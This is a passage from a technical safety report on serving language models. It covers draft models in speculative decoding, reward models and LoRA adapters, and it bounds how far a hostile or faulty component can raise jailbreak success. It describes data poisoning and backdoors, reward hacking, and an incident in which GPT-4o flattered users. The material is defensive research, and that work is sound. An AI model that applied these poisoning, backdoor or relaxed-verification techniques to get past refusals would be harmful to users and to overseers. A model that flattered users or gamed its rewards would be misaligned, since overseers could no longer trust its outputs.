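The result covers temperature zero, one version of vLLM, two model families and single-turn prompts. Kadadekar did not test tree-based drafting methods such as EAGLE and Medusa, which propose several branching continuations at once. A further run with a 70-billion-parameter target model had no comparison without a draft model, so it cannot show that running with and without one is equivalent. Kadadekar tried the hostile draft model with only one target model. An operator who repeats that test should log how many draft tokens the server accepts. If the number doesn't fall sharply,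 as it should, the server may never have loaded the hostile model.

At higher temperatures, answers vary by chance, so a byte-for-byte comparison doesn't work. The operator can instead give the drafting and verifying code fixed probabilities, such as those in the example, and count the results. In 100,000 draws, a correct implementation should comply about 10,000 times, and chance would rarely move the count by more than 200. The misreported temperature described above would give about 16,000. This test takes seconds and doesn't require a language model.

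### What relaxed verification changes

Exact verification often rejects a draft token that would have served just as well, such as a synonym. Developers who want more speed therefore accept some tokens that the exact rule would reject. One simple method adds a constant tolerance to the acceptance probability. In the example, a tolerance of 0.2 raises the chance of accepting "comply" from 0.125 to 0.325. The draft model proposes "comply" 80% of the time, so the service now complies in $0.8 \times 0.325 = 0.26$ of cases, up from 0.1. The target model has not changed, so testing it alone would still show a 10% compliance rate.

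*Efficient Adaptive Rejection Sampling for Accelerating Speculative Decoding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a tolerance of this kind but adjusts it to the target model's uncertainty, to avoid rejecting tokens by chance when several are plausible. The target model may be uncertain in this way when it is about equally likely to refuse a request or comply with it. The verifier would then apply its loosest check to the requests where refusal is least certain.

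*Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on how far a relaxed rule can move the probabilities of one token. With a constant tolerance $\epsilon$ and the usual replacement step, the bound is $\epsilon$ for any draft model. In the example, the worst draft model always proposes "comply" and raises compliance to 0.3.

For a single token, the replacement test therefore gives the result "bounded". But an answer may have hundreds of tokens, and a hostile draft model gets another chance at each one. With a tolerance of 0.2, it would have about an 89% chance of inserting at least one token of its choice among the first ten. The answer as a whole has no useful limit, so this relaxed verification puts the draft model inside the trusted base.

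Zhang and colleagues also measured what six relaxed methods do with ordinary draft models. Their main experiments paired an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a 0.6-billion-parameter draft model, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a 1-billion-parameter one. They used 200 jailbreak prompts from four public collections, 200 prompt injections (inputs with planted instructions that conflict with the intended task), 164 programming problems and 200 school mathematics problems. To compare results on different scales, they calculated the share of the target model's advantage over the draft model that survives:

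$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{score with drafting} - \text{draft model's score}}{\text{target model's score} - \text{draft model's score}}$$

A retention of 1 means the service performs as well as the target model, and 0 means it does no better than the draft model. On the jailbreak prompts, the score is the share of attacks that fail. The Qwen3 target model scored 0.895 and its draft model 0.195. LossySD, the method with a constant tolerance, had a retention of 0.708, so its score was $0.195 + 0.708 \times 0.7 = 0.691$. About 31% of the attacks therefore succeeded, compared with 10.5% against the target model alone.

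The table gives results for the Qwen3 pair, with the other attack success rates converted in the same way. Each figure for a relaxed method is an average over settings from cautious to aggressive.

| Method | When it accepts a draft token | Retention, jailbreaks | Attack success rate | Retention, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact verification | With the exact probability | 1.019 | 9% | 1.000 |
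| MARS | It is the target's first choice, or a close second | 0.993 | 11% | 0.998 |
| FSD | The two models' distributions are similar enough | 0.927 | 16% | 0.940 |
| FLy | It is the target's first choice, or the target is uncertain | 0.826 | 23% | 0.951 |
| LossySD | With the exact probability plus a constant | 0.708 | 31% | 0.925 |
| BiLD | The draft model is confident and the target doesn't find the token too unlikely | 0.674 | 33% | 0.945 |
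| SpecCascade | It passes the exact test against a mixture of the two models' preferences | 0.566 | 41% | 0.831 |

An engineer who checked only the mathematics scores would approve most of these methods. Zhang and colleagues also found that resistance to attacks often starts to fall when the verifier accepts about 30% of draft tokens, while the mathematics and programming scores of several methods stay near baseline until about 70%.

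The ranking depends on the models. FSD looks fairly safe in the table, but with the Llama pair its retention on jailbreaks was 0.610, which corresponds to an attack success rate of about 40%. MARS stayed close to the target model with Qwen3, but sped up answers to jailbreak prompts by only 13%. The measurements are also noisy. Exact verification should have a retention of 1, but scored 0.909 on jailbreaks with the Llama pair, perhaps partly because of rounding and an inconsistent judge model. Small differences between methods therefore mean little, but the relaxed methods averaged 0.682 on the same test, well below exact verification's 0.909.

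Kadadekar also tested a relaxed rule, called typical acceptance, and found no significant change in safety. Zhang and colleagues also ran their main experiments at temperature zero, so the difference in results probably comes from the formula. At that temperature, typical acceptance reduces to almost the same comparison as exact verification, but a constant tolerance of 0.2 still lets through one wrong token in five. The label "relaxed" is therefore too vague for a safety case, which should state the acceptance rule and its settings. It should also record who can change them, since mainstream serving programs support both exact and relaxed modes and an engineer can switch between them with a line of configuration.

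### Why early tokens matter most

Zhang and colleagues explain the gap between safety and usefulness with a second bound. Let $\mathrm{TV}_t$ be the largest distance between the relaxed and exact probabilities at position $t$. Let $I_t$ be the largest difference that the choice of token at that position can make to the expected final score. The change in the average score is then at most

$$\sum_t \mathrm{TV}_t \cdot I_t.$$

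A deviation from the target model does the most damage at positions where the choice of token strongly affects the score. To estimate this effect, the researchers took the most probable tokens at a position, had the target model finish the answer several times after each one, and compared the average scores. For mathematics and programming, the effect was spread across the answer, since a mistake in any step can spoil the result. For jailbreaks and prompt injections, it was largest in the first few tokens, as expected if safety alignment is shallow. The relaxed methods also departed furthest from the target model in those tokens.

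Their remedy, SecureSD, uses exact verification for the first $L$ tokens of the answer and the relaxed rule after that. With Qwen3, one exact token was enough to raise average retention on jailbreaks by 0.270, from 0.782 to slightly above 1. With Llama, one token added only 0.042, but four added 0.321 and brought the average from 0.682 back to the target model's level. The average speed-up, about 1.74 times, fell by only 0.008. Retention on prompt injections improved less. With Qwen3, the average rose from 0.700 to 0.814 with one exact token and to 0.924 with eight.

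An attacker who knows about the defence could try to delay the harmful part until after the exact tokens. Zhang and colleagues tested 200 prompt injections that first made the model repeat the original question, with $L$ set to 12. Against Qwen3, the attacks succeeded 58.5% of the time with relaxed verification alone and 39.5% with SecureSD, close to the target model's 37.5%. According to the researchers, a correct opening makes the target and draft models disagree more often afterwards, so the verifier rejects more of the harmful continuation.

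All of these experiments used ordinary draft models, so they measure how current draft models behave but not how much a draft model could influence the output. A hostile one could wait until the relaxed rule takes over and then propose harmful tokens at every position. Lyu and colleagues' finding about harmful passages inside a refusal suggests that a few such tokens could be enough to make an answer harmful. SecureSD is a good fix for an operator who trusts the draft model's source and wants the speed, but the draft model remains part of the trusted base.

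### Draft models that do safety work

Some designs give the small model a safety role on purpose. Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding, the method in which Wang and colleagues blend a safety-trained small model into the output, combines the two models' probabilities as

$$P_{\text{target}}(x) + \alpha\,\big(P_{\text{small}}(x) - P_{\text{target}}(x)\big)$$

and changes the weight $\alpha$ during the answer. To decide when, it tracks the match ratio, which is the share of recent tokens that the small model proposed and the combined distribution accepted. The two models usually agree on harmless requests. A low ratio suggests a jailbreak, and the system responds by raising $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 0.8 in the Llama-2 experiments. It also widens the choice of tokens. In the normal mode, it mostly considers tokens that both models rank highly, and in the safety mode it considers the top tokens of either.

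The method works well against attacks that supply the start of the answer. When the researchers forced the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model to begin its answer with 20 harmful tokens, the attack succeeded 32.4% of the time without the method and 5.5% with it. For the less carefully aligned Vicuna model, the rate fell from 68.8% to 10.3%. Generation was also faster, taking 29% less time per token on the larger Llama model. The main drawback was that this model's mathematics score fell from 32.3% to 26.5%. In a separate test on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, wrongful refusals of harmless but sensitive questions rose only from 20.0% to 20.8%.

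This small model is inside the trusted base. With $\alpha$ at 0.8 and the refusal probabilities from the earlier example, 0.9 for the target model and 0.2 for the small model, the combined system would refuse only 34% of the time. The switching rule makes a bad replacement worse because it gives the small model more weight when the two models disagree. Disagreement is a useful warning when the small model is the safer of the two, but if someone has replaced it with a hostile model, the hostile model gets the extra weight.

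Kadadekar used these published results to check that the equivalence screen can detect a real change. Cohen's *h* was between 0.53 and 1.30 for Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding, compared with at most 0.024 for refusals of harmful requests in Kadadekar's own tests. An operator who sees "speculative decoding" in an inventory should therefore ask whether the small model only proposes tokens or also shapes the final probabilities. Other small models that directly alter the target's probabilities should be checked just as carefully.

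*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) uses draft models to screen prompts before the target model runs. A guard classifier that reads only the prompt misses many disguised attacks. LlamaGuard 2, for example, caught 71.6% of one kind of automated jailbreak aimed at a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. A guard that also reads the answer has more information, but the large model must first do the computation for a long answer. Cai and colleagues have small models, of 125 million to 1 billion parameters, write several quick answers to the prompt. The guard reads the prompt together with these drafts and decides whether to pass the prompt on. The method relies on transfer, the tendency of a jailbreak written for one model to work on others.

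This design reduced the rate of missed jailbreaks by 32.4% on average compared with the guard that saw only the prompt. Compared with the guard that read the large model's answer, it reduced misses by 17.4% on average and cut response time by 97%. It kept the same 98% accuracy on harmless prompts. The reductions in misses varied widely, with standard deviations of about 33% and 45%, so an operator should measure the benefit on their own models and attacks.

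The worst replacement here is a draft model that gives a bland, harmless answer to everything. Its drafts would give the guard no sign of an attack and might even make the guard less likely to flag one, though the target model's own refusals would remain. The draft model is therefore in the trusted base if the operator's tests relied on the screen stopping attacks to reach the promised rate. If the target model met the threshold without the screen, a bad draft model can only remove an extra layer of protection or block harmless users. An attacker who knows which small models the service uses could also look for prompts that work on the target model but fail on the draft models.

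### Leaks and slowdowns

Exact verification preserves the target model's output probabilities but doesn't control when tokens arrive, so it does not stop the packet-size leak that Wei and colleagues demonstrated. Some drafting methods look up likely continuations in a collection of documents, and Kadadekar notes that the same attack could extract text from such a datastore at more than 25 tokens per second. A company that uses private documents for drafting could therefore expose them. The analysis behind a confidentiality guarantee should cover the drafting method, its data and how the server groups tokens into packets.

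Attackers can also target the speed-up. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Prompts for Acceptance Collapse in Speculative Decoding*, studied an attacker who can add a few tokens to a prompt but cannot change the models or the server. The attacker needs copies of both models to prepare the text. On school mathematics problems, adding five tokens raised the average time per answer by 62.3%, from 26.05 to 42.29 seconds, while accuracy fell only from 82.1% to 80.2%. With EAGLE-3, a drafting method that reuses the target model's internal activations, generation speed dropped by 76.9%.

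The same added text slowed programming tasks by 141.8%, but there it also reduced the share of correct programs from 82.9% to 68.3%. This is consistent with the exactness theorem because the added text changes the target model's prompt, and the output still follows that model's distribution for the changed prompt.

*Mistletoe* (Sun, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar attack on Vicuna models with five drafting methods. The attack roughly halved the average speed-up on conversation, programming and mathematics. In one of the paper's tests, perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, rose from 2.5 to 49.2. This gives reason to doubt the paper's claims that the attack is stealthy and preserves text quality, since a monitor might notice such unusual output. The attack by Wang, Zhou and colleagues is harder to spot on mathematics problems, where most answers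 remain correct.

Filters that look for strange prompts may also miss the attack, because five odd tokens have little effect on the average for a long prompt. Wang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that the server monitor its acceptance rate instead. If the rate falls far below normal for that type of request, the server can switch off drafting and run the target model alone. They did not test this defence, and the first attacked request would still be slow. With exact verification, switching off drafting does not change the distribution of answers, apart from the rounding differences that Kadadekar measured, so an operator can automate the switch without repeating the safety tests. If verification is relaxed or the draft model contributes to safety, the operator would first have to test the service with and without drafting.

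## Checking reward models and other small models that choose the output

The service uses a reward model's scores to choose an answer, so nothing corrects those scores the way exact verification corrects a draft model's proposals. The damage a bad reward model can do depends on whether developers use it in training or at run time.

In training, the reward model scores the target model's answers, and developers adjust the target model's weights towards higher scores. The finished service no longer contains the reward model, but its scores have shaped the weights. Similarly, a compiler doesn't run alongside the program it produced, but a faulty compiler can produce a faulty program, so seL4's original proof had to assume a correct one. When a service uses a reward model at run time, the model influences every answer, but only through the code that uses its scores. By reading that code, the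 operator can sometimes calculate the most harm that any reward model could do.

### Choosing among finished answers

The customer-service assistant generates 16 candidate answers and returns the one its reward model scores highest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes this method, called best-of-n, as *n* independent draws from one model followed by a choice. The reward model cannot write or edit an answer, so at worst it picks a harmful candidate whenever there is one.

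Suppose the target model answers a prompt harmfully with probability $p$. All $n$ candidates are then harmless with probability $(1-p)^n$, so even the most hostile reward model cannot raise the probability of a harmful answer above

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For $p = 0.001$, the limit is about 1.6% with 16 candidates and 6.2% with 64. When $p$ is small, the limit is close to $np$, which gives the sixteenfold increase in the replacement test.

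The value of $p$ varies between prompts, and the operator knows only its average. Applying the formula to that average still gives a valid upper limit on the overall rate of harmful output, because the curve flattens as $p$ rises, so variation between prompts can only lower the rate. In the extreme case, the model always answers one prompt in 1,000 harmfully and always answers the rest safely, so choosing among 16 candidates leaves the rate at one in 1,000.

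Testing takes more samples if the reward model is left untrusted. To show with 95% confidence that at most one candidate in 16,000 is harmful, the required rate, testers need about 48,000 sampled answers, none of them harmful. A rate of one in 1,000 would need about 3,000. If the reward model chose among four candidates instead of 16, about 12,000 would be enough.

The limit also depends on the selection code. Some services generate candidates until one scores above a threshold. A hostile reward model could then reject every harmless answer until a harmful one appeared, so the code needs a maximum number of attempts, which becomes $n$ in the formula. Other services score unfinished answers and continue only the best. The reward model then chooses at every stage, so two stages with 16 options each could make a rare harmful answer up to 256 times as likely.

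### Guiding each token

A small model can also influence the answer while the target model is writing it. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, give the ideal form of this method, in which an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has the probability

$$\rho_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\rho_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Here $\rho_{\text{base}}$ is the probability without guidance, $r$ is the reward model's score, and a smaller $\beta$ gives the score more weight. $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Real services approximate this distribution by adjusting each token's probability according to the finished answer's predicted score.

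In one of the paper's examples, a model gives a politically slanted answer with probability 0.9 and a neutral one with probability 0.1. With $\beta = 1$, scoring the slanted answer 1 and the neutral answer 2 raises the neutral answer's probability to 0.23, and scoring them 0 and 3 raises it to 0.69. Wang, Lin and colleagues exaggerate the scores to overcome the model's bias. A hostile reward model could use the same three-point gap to suppress a refusal that the target model would otherwise give 90% of the time.

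If the scores have no limit, the exponential can outweigh any probability above zero, and the reward model is inside the trusted base. Now suppose the code forces every score to lie between 0 and $B$. The most harmful choice is to give $B$ to harmful answers and 0 to all others, which multiplies the odds of harm by $e^{B/\beta}$. A probability of $p$ can then rise to at most

$$\frac{p\,e^{B/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{B/\beta}}.$$

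The table applies this limit to a target model that gives one harmful answer in 1,000.

| $B/\beta$ | Largest increase in the odds | Highest rate of harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 0.73% |
| 5 | 148 times | 12.9% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 95.7% |

When $B/\beta$ is about 2.8, a hostile reward model has as much power over the output as one that chooses among 16 candidates. Wang, Lin and colleagues also prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the guided and unguided models grows at most in proportion to $B/\beta$.

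These limits assume one score for the whole answer. If the service applies a new score at every token, the factors multiply. Ten tokens with a ratio of 2 could raise the odds by $e^{20}$, so the whole answer has no useful limit, as with relaxed verification. The scores also need a floor, because the plain cap that Wang, Lin and colleagues tested only lowers scores above $B$. A hostile reward model could bypass it by giving refusals a score of −1,000.

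Their experiments show that caps do help with honest reward models. They guided Qwen3-8B with ARGS, a method that adds a reward model's weighted score to the log-probability of each likely next token. GPT-4 compared 300 guided answers with unguided ones. At the lowest weight, uncapped scores did no damage. As the weight increased, the reward model's scores kept rising, but the share of guided answers that GPT-4 judged at least as good as the unguided ones fell below 40%. Capping each token's score at 5 reduced the damage, and a cap of 2 prevented it.

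A plain cap can also remove much of the benefit, because all answers above it get the same score. With a method called controlled decoding, the average reward was 2.95 without guidance, 3.10 with uncapped guidance and 2.96 with a cap. Wang, Lin and colleagues therefore recommend setting a threshold for each prompt and giving answers above it scores near the cap $B$ and those below it scores near 0, which raised the average to 3.37. However, the best values of $B$ they report are between 10 and 15. With $\beta = 1$, a cap that high would let a hostile reward model raise a 0.1% rate of harm to more than 95%, so a cap chosen to improve answers may be much too loose for security.

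### Blending in a small model's probabilities

Some systems mix the probabilities of a small aligned model into those of a larger one, as Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding does. Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *To Intervene or Not*, use this approach to improve the behaviour of large models that have had no alignment training. Their method, BlendIn, consults the small model only when the large model's most probable token has a probability below 0.4. It then computes

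$$P_{\text{blend}} = \alpha P_{\text{small}} + (1-\alpha) P_{\text{large}}$$

and takes the token with the highest result.

A small model with a fixed weight $\alpha$ can change the probability of any token by at most $\alpha$. BlendIn increases $\alpha$ with the small model's confidence. By default, $\alpha$ is the small model's highest probability divided by the sum of both models' highest probabilities, plus a small bonus when the models agree. A small model that always assigned a probability of 1 to its chosen token would get a weight of at least 1/1.4, or 71%, so its token would be the most probable one every time the system consulted it. An unaligned small model with enough weight can override the larger model's refusals.

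Honest small models can also reduce performance. Gan and colleagues tested an earlier method on nine models and six benchmarks. In that method, the small model's token replaces the large model's wherever the large model is uncertain. Some pairs improved and others got much worse. When a small Qwen model guided a larger Qwen model, performance fell on all six benchmarks. Results were generally worse when the small model supplied more than 20% of the tokens, but limiting its share to 15% hurt the difficult pairs further because it discarded good suggestions as well as bad ones. BlendIn improved such pairs by up to 50%. An operator should test the exact pair of models in use and monitor how often the small one intervenes. If the large model has no alignment training, its refusals depend on the small model, so the small model is part of the trusted base.

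### Failures without an attacker

A reward model only approximates what people want, so a service that searches for high scores will find answers that the model overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking. Khalaf and colleagues compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value.

More candidates can make the problem worse, by the same arithmetic that limits a hostile reward model. With $n$ candidates, the winner is among the reward model's top-scoring 5% of answers with probability $1-0.95^n$, which is 56% for 16 candidates and 96% for 64. A reward model that is wrong only about those answers will therefore still make most of its selections from them.

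Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the true quality of the chosen answer either moves in one direction as $n$ grows or turns exactly once. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it also allows quality to keep rising. Its practical value is that a single turning point is easy to find. Let $u$ be a candidate's rank by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let $r_t(u)$ be the true quality at that rank. The winner's rank has density $nu^{n-1}$, so expected quality stops changing when

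$$\int_0^1 r_t(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0.$$

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, solves this equation using a sample of answers scored by both the reward model and a more reliable judge. It can also tune a softer rule, which picks each candidate with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$. A small $\lambda$ makes the choice nearly random, and a large one gives best-of-n. In a test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, the researchers made the scores misleading only in the top 5%. With about 50 or more candidates, the tuned soft rule achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n. When a reward model disagreed with the judge throughout, the best setting was to ignore its scores. The tuning depends on the judge's accuracy, and it applies only to the reward model that the operator calibrated. A hostile replacement could defeat the soft rule by inflating the differences between its scores.

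In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured how far the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model can fall. On school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and dropped to 71.5% with 512 candidates. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it dropped from 17.3% to 1.7%.

Their remedy lowers the scores of unusual answers. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers, then subtract a penalty that grows with the prediction error. With 512 candidates, this raised accuracy to 81.1% on the mathematics problems and 11.0% on the reasoning tasks. Choosing by the penalty alone reached 22.1% on the reasoning tasks, so including the reward model's scores lowered accuracy there. These figures measure correctness, and the rate of harmful answers may change differently as the number of candidates grows. An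 operator should measure that rate at the number of candidates the service uses.

Reward models built in good faith also often pick different answers. Wang, Lin and colleagues had Qwen3 write ten answers to each of 300 prompts and ranked them with several public reward models. Two of the models ranked the same answer first for only 19.7% of the prompts, and another pair did so for 35.7%. Replacing one such model with another can therefore change most of what users read, so the operator should repeat the safety tests after a replacement.

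Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, try to reduce the effect of scoring errors by replacing the exponential weight with a pass mark. A small classifier reads the target model's activations and estimates the probability that the finished answer will be safe. The service draws several candidates for the next token and accepts the first whose estimate is at least $c$. If none passes, it takes the highest. If the estimates were exact and some token always passed, the filter could not reduce expected safety, and it would disturb at most this share of the answers that would have been safe anyway:

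$$\frac{c}{1-c}\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1-p}{p}\right],$$

where $p$ is the probability of a safe answer without the filter. If $p$ is 0.9 for every prompt and $c$ is 0.2, the limit is 2.8%. Because a real classifier makes errors, the researchers instead set $c$ using a separate sample of safe answers, and the measured rate of needless interventions stayed close to the target.

They also added random noise to the estimates, with a standard deviation up to twice the estimates' normal variation. On three datasets, the share of harmless answers was 84%, 76% and 86% without the filter, and 93.5%, 93.5% and 92.5% with it. With the most noise, the filter's results were 94.5%, 87.5% and 89.5%. The filter did better than controlled decoding, which uses exponential weights, in 14 of 15 comparisons, but several differences were within the margin of error. The same Llama model labelled the classifier's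 training data and graded the final answers, so the results may overstate how well the method works.

Random errors partly cancel out over a long answer, but an attacker's errors would all push the same way. With the filter, a hostile classifier could reject every candidate token except the most harmful one. With exponential weighting and estimates between 0 and 1, it could multiply a token's odds by at most $e^{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the weighting. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the weakest setting Einbinder and colleagues compared, that limit is 1.22. The filter therefore copes better with small errors but can give a hostile classifier more power at each token.

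Operators can test a reward model directly by changing its input in ways that should not affect its preferences. In one example from *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), a reward model preferred a correct date to a wrong one, but the preference reversed when the researchers added a warning to the correct answer and described the wrong one as helpful and safe. The researchers also studied reward models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In those models, one meaningless word in the prompt was enough to reverse the preference.

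To detect such reversals, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. A classifier trained on these features detected reversed preferences much better than one trained on the raw activations. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a method that also uses the reward model's activations. It trains one model to find answers that the reward model scores too highly and another to detect them. Both detectors learn from examples, so they may miss an unfamiliar trigger.

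### Reward models used in training

Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers, with the better answer in each pair labeled. An attacker who can change some of these pairs may be able to plant a backdoor in the target model, as Rando and Tramèr (2023) showed in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, studied what happens when attackers poison more than one stage of training.

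The researchers used Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They first trained each model on example answers, including 4,500 refusals. They then used preference pairs, either directly through DPO or by training a reward model and optimising against it with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The attacker could replace a small share of the data but not alter the training code. The researchers measured the attack's success as the share of harmful questions containing the trigger that got a harmful answer.

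Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples, about 90 in all, gave the attack a success rate above 90% after the first stage. Clean preference training then brought that rate close to zero. The table shows the results for the smallest Qwen model after DPO.

| Refusal examples poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
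| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that splitting a fixed amount of poison between the stages works better than concentrating it in one. But their totals add percentages of two different datasets, so equal totals do not mean equal numbers of changed examples. In the PPO experiments, poisoning 5% of the reward model's training pairs had almost no effect by itself. When 2% of the refusal examples were also poisoned, the attack succeeded on the larger models, though not on the smallest. A developer who checked each dataset's effect separately could therefore have approved both.

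Clean training at a later stage may not remove a backdoor. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), researchers planted one in coding agents, then trained them further with ordinary reinforcement learning. The agents regained most or all of their lost usefulness, and the attack remained about as successful as before. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) found that later harmless training can strengthen a backdoor that makes a model send the user's prompt to an outside server and use the reply. Sanderson and colleagues' result may differ because their preference training favoured harmless answers, which directly opposes a backdoor that produces harmful ones. Training that rewards only success at a task doesn't penalise a backdoor that doesn't interfere with the task, and may reinforce one that helps.

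Replacing the reward model with a fixed rule, such as a program that checks a mathematical answer, removes the preference labels but not the other training data. Sanderson and colleagues describe GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method often used with such rules, as essentially robust to preference poisoning for this reason. But Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, planted a backdoor during this kind of training by poisoning less than 2% of the training data, without changing the checking program. The trigger reduced safety performance by 73% on average.

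An operator who tests the finished target model will usually notice if a bad reward model has made it more harmful in general, but will miss a backdoor unless the tests include its trigger. Developers therefore need to control who can change the data at every stage, and to run safety tests between stages and after the last one.

A training reward can also cause harm when everyone involved is honest. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this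 and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's automated tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. It finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about a day.

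The explanation is OpenAI's early assessment, and the company published no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings from the other changes. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In both accounts, the ratings were genuine but counted for too much. The trusted base should therefore include the relative weights of the reward signals as well as the signals. A developer who adds a signal should test the finished model for any behaviour that the existing signals were restraining. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems of this kind as grounds for blocking a launch.

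## Checking adapters alone, in combination and at the precision served

An adapter changes the target model's weights after the developer has tested them, so the developer's safety results may no longer apply. In the example pipeline, the operator trained the product adapter, a stranger trained the legal one, and the service runs both at once. The operator has to check each adapter alone, then both together, and then both together in the number format the server uses.

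### How a small file changes a large model

Let $W$ be one weight matrix of the frozen base model, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$W' = W + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}$$

For an input $x$, the layer now computes $Wx + BAx$. The adapter file stores only $B$ and $A$, which takes $r(d+k)$ numbers. This is far fewer than the $dk$ numbers in $W$ because the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ and $k$. An attention matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, $B$ and $A$ have 65,536 numbers each, so the adapter stores 131,072 for this layer, or 0.8% as many. Across all 224 matrices of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the adapter stores 42 million numbers, about 0.5% of the model's parameter count.

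The product $BA$ has as many entries as $W$, so this small file can change every weight in the matrix. The low rank restricts only the directions of the change, since for any input the layer's output can change only by a linear combination of the 16 columns of $B$. This is a weak restriction for safety. Even at rank 1, $BAx$ is a fixed vector multiplied by a number that depends on the input, so the adapter can strengthen or cancel one direction in the output whenever the input contains a certain pattern. If refusal depends heavily on one direction, that may be enough to change whether the model refuses.

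Lowering an adapter's rank offers little protection against backdoors. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) trained adapters at three ranks with the same amount of poisoned data. The backdoor worked 53% of the time at rank 8 and every time at ranks 16 and 32, while accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed.

An adapter also comes with a configuration file containing a number $\alpha$, and the software usually multiplies $BA$ by $\alpha/r$ before adding it. Anyone who can edit that number can double the adapter's effect or remove it, so the configuration file needs the same protection as the weights. No useful limit applies to either file, and both belong in the trusted base under the replacement test.

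### Harmless training data can weaken refusal

An adapter can make a model less safe even if nobody intended it to. In 2023, Qi and a different group of colleagues reported that fine-tuning an aligned model on ordinary instructions could weaken its safety training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites later papers with the same result and lists several proposed causes, including that alignment is shallow, that it depends on a small share of the weights, and that further training tends to pull the model back towards its pretrained behaviour.

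Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, measured how often this happens in newer models. They trained adapters for eight chat models on five harmless datasets, using 1,600 examples and three random seeds for each combination. They also fine-tuned all the weights of two of the models, for a total of 138 fine-tuned versions. Each version was given 288 harmful requests, and another language model judged whether it complied. The compliance rate rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions.

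| Model | Compliance without an adapter | Adapters that raised it by at least 10 points | Compliance with those adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 34–59% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 9 of 15 | 23–34% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 9 of 15 | 46–92% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 4 of 15 | 18–24% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 10 of 15 | 12–48% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 7 of 15 | 13–36% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 9 of 15 | 13–22% |
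| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 11–22% |

Full fine-tuning did more damage than an adapter. The Llama model complied with 54% to 84% of the requests after full fine-tuning on the three datasets that had weakened it most.

Those three datasets contain general instructions and coding requests. Training on school mathematics or medical exam questions mostly left refusal intact. When asked how to rob a bank, the Llama model trained on the general dataset Alpaca began to plan the heist, while the one trained on mathematics still refused. But the mathematics data raised compliance in OLMo-2-13B by 23 to 35 points. Runs that differed only in their random seed could also end up as much as 26 points apart. An operator therefore cannot approve a dataset or training procedure once and assume every adapter it produces will be safe, so the product adapter in the example needs a safety test as much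 as the stranger's does.

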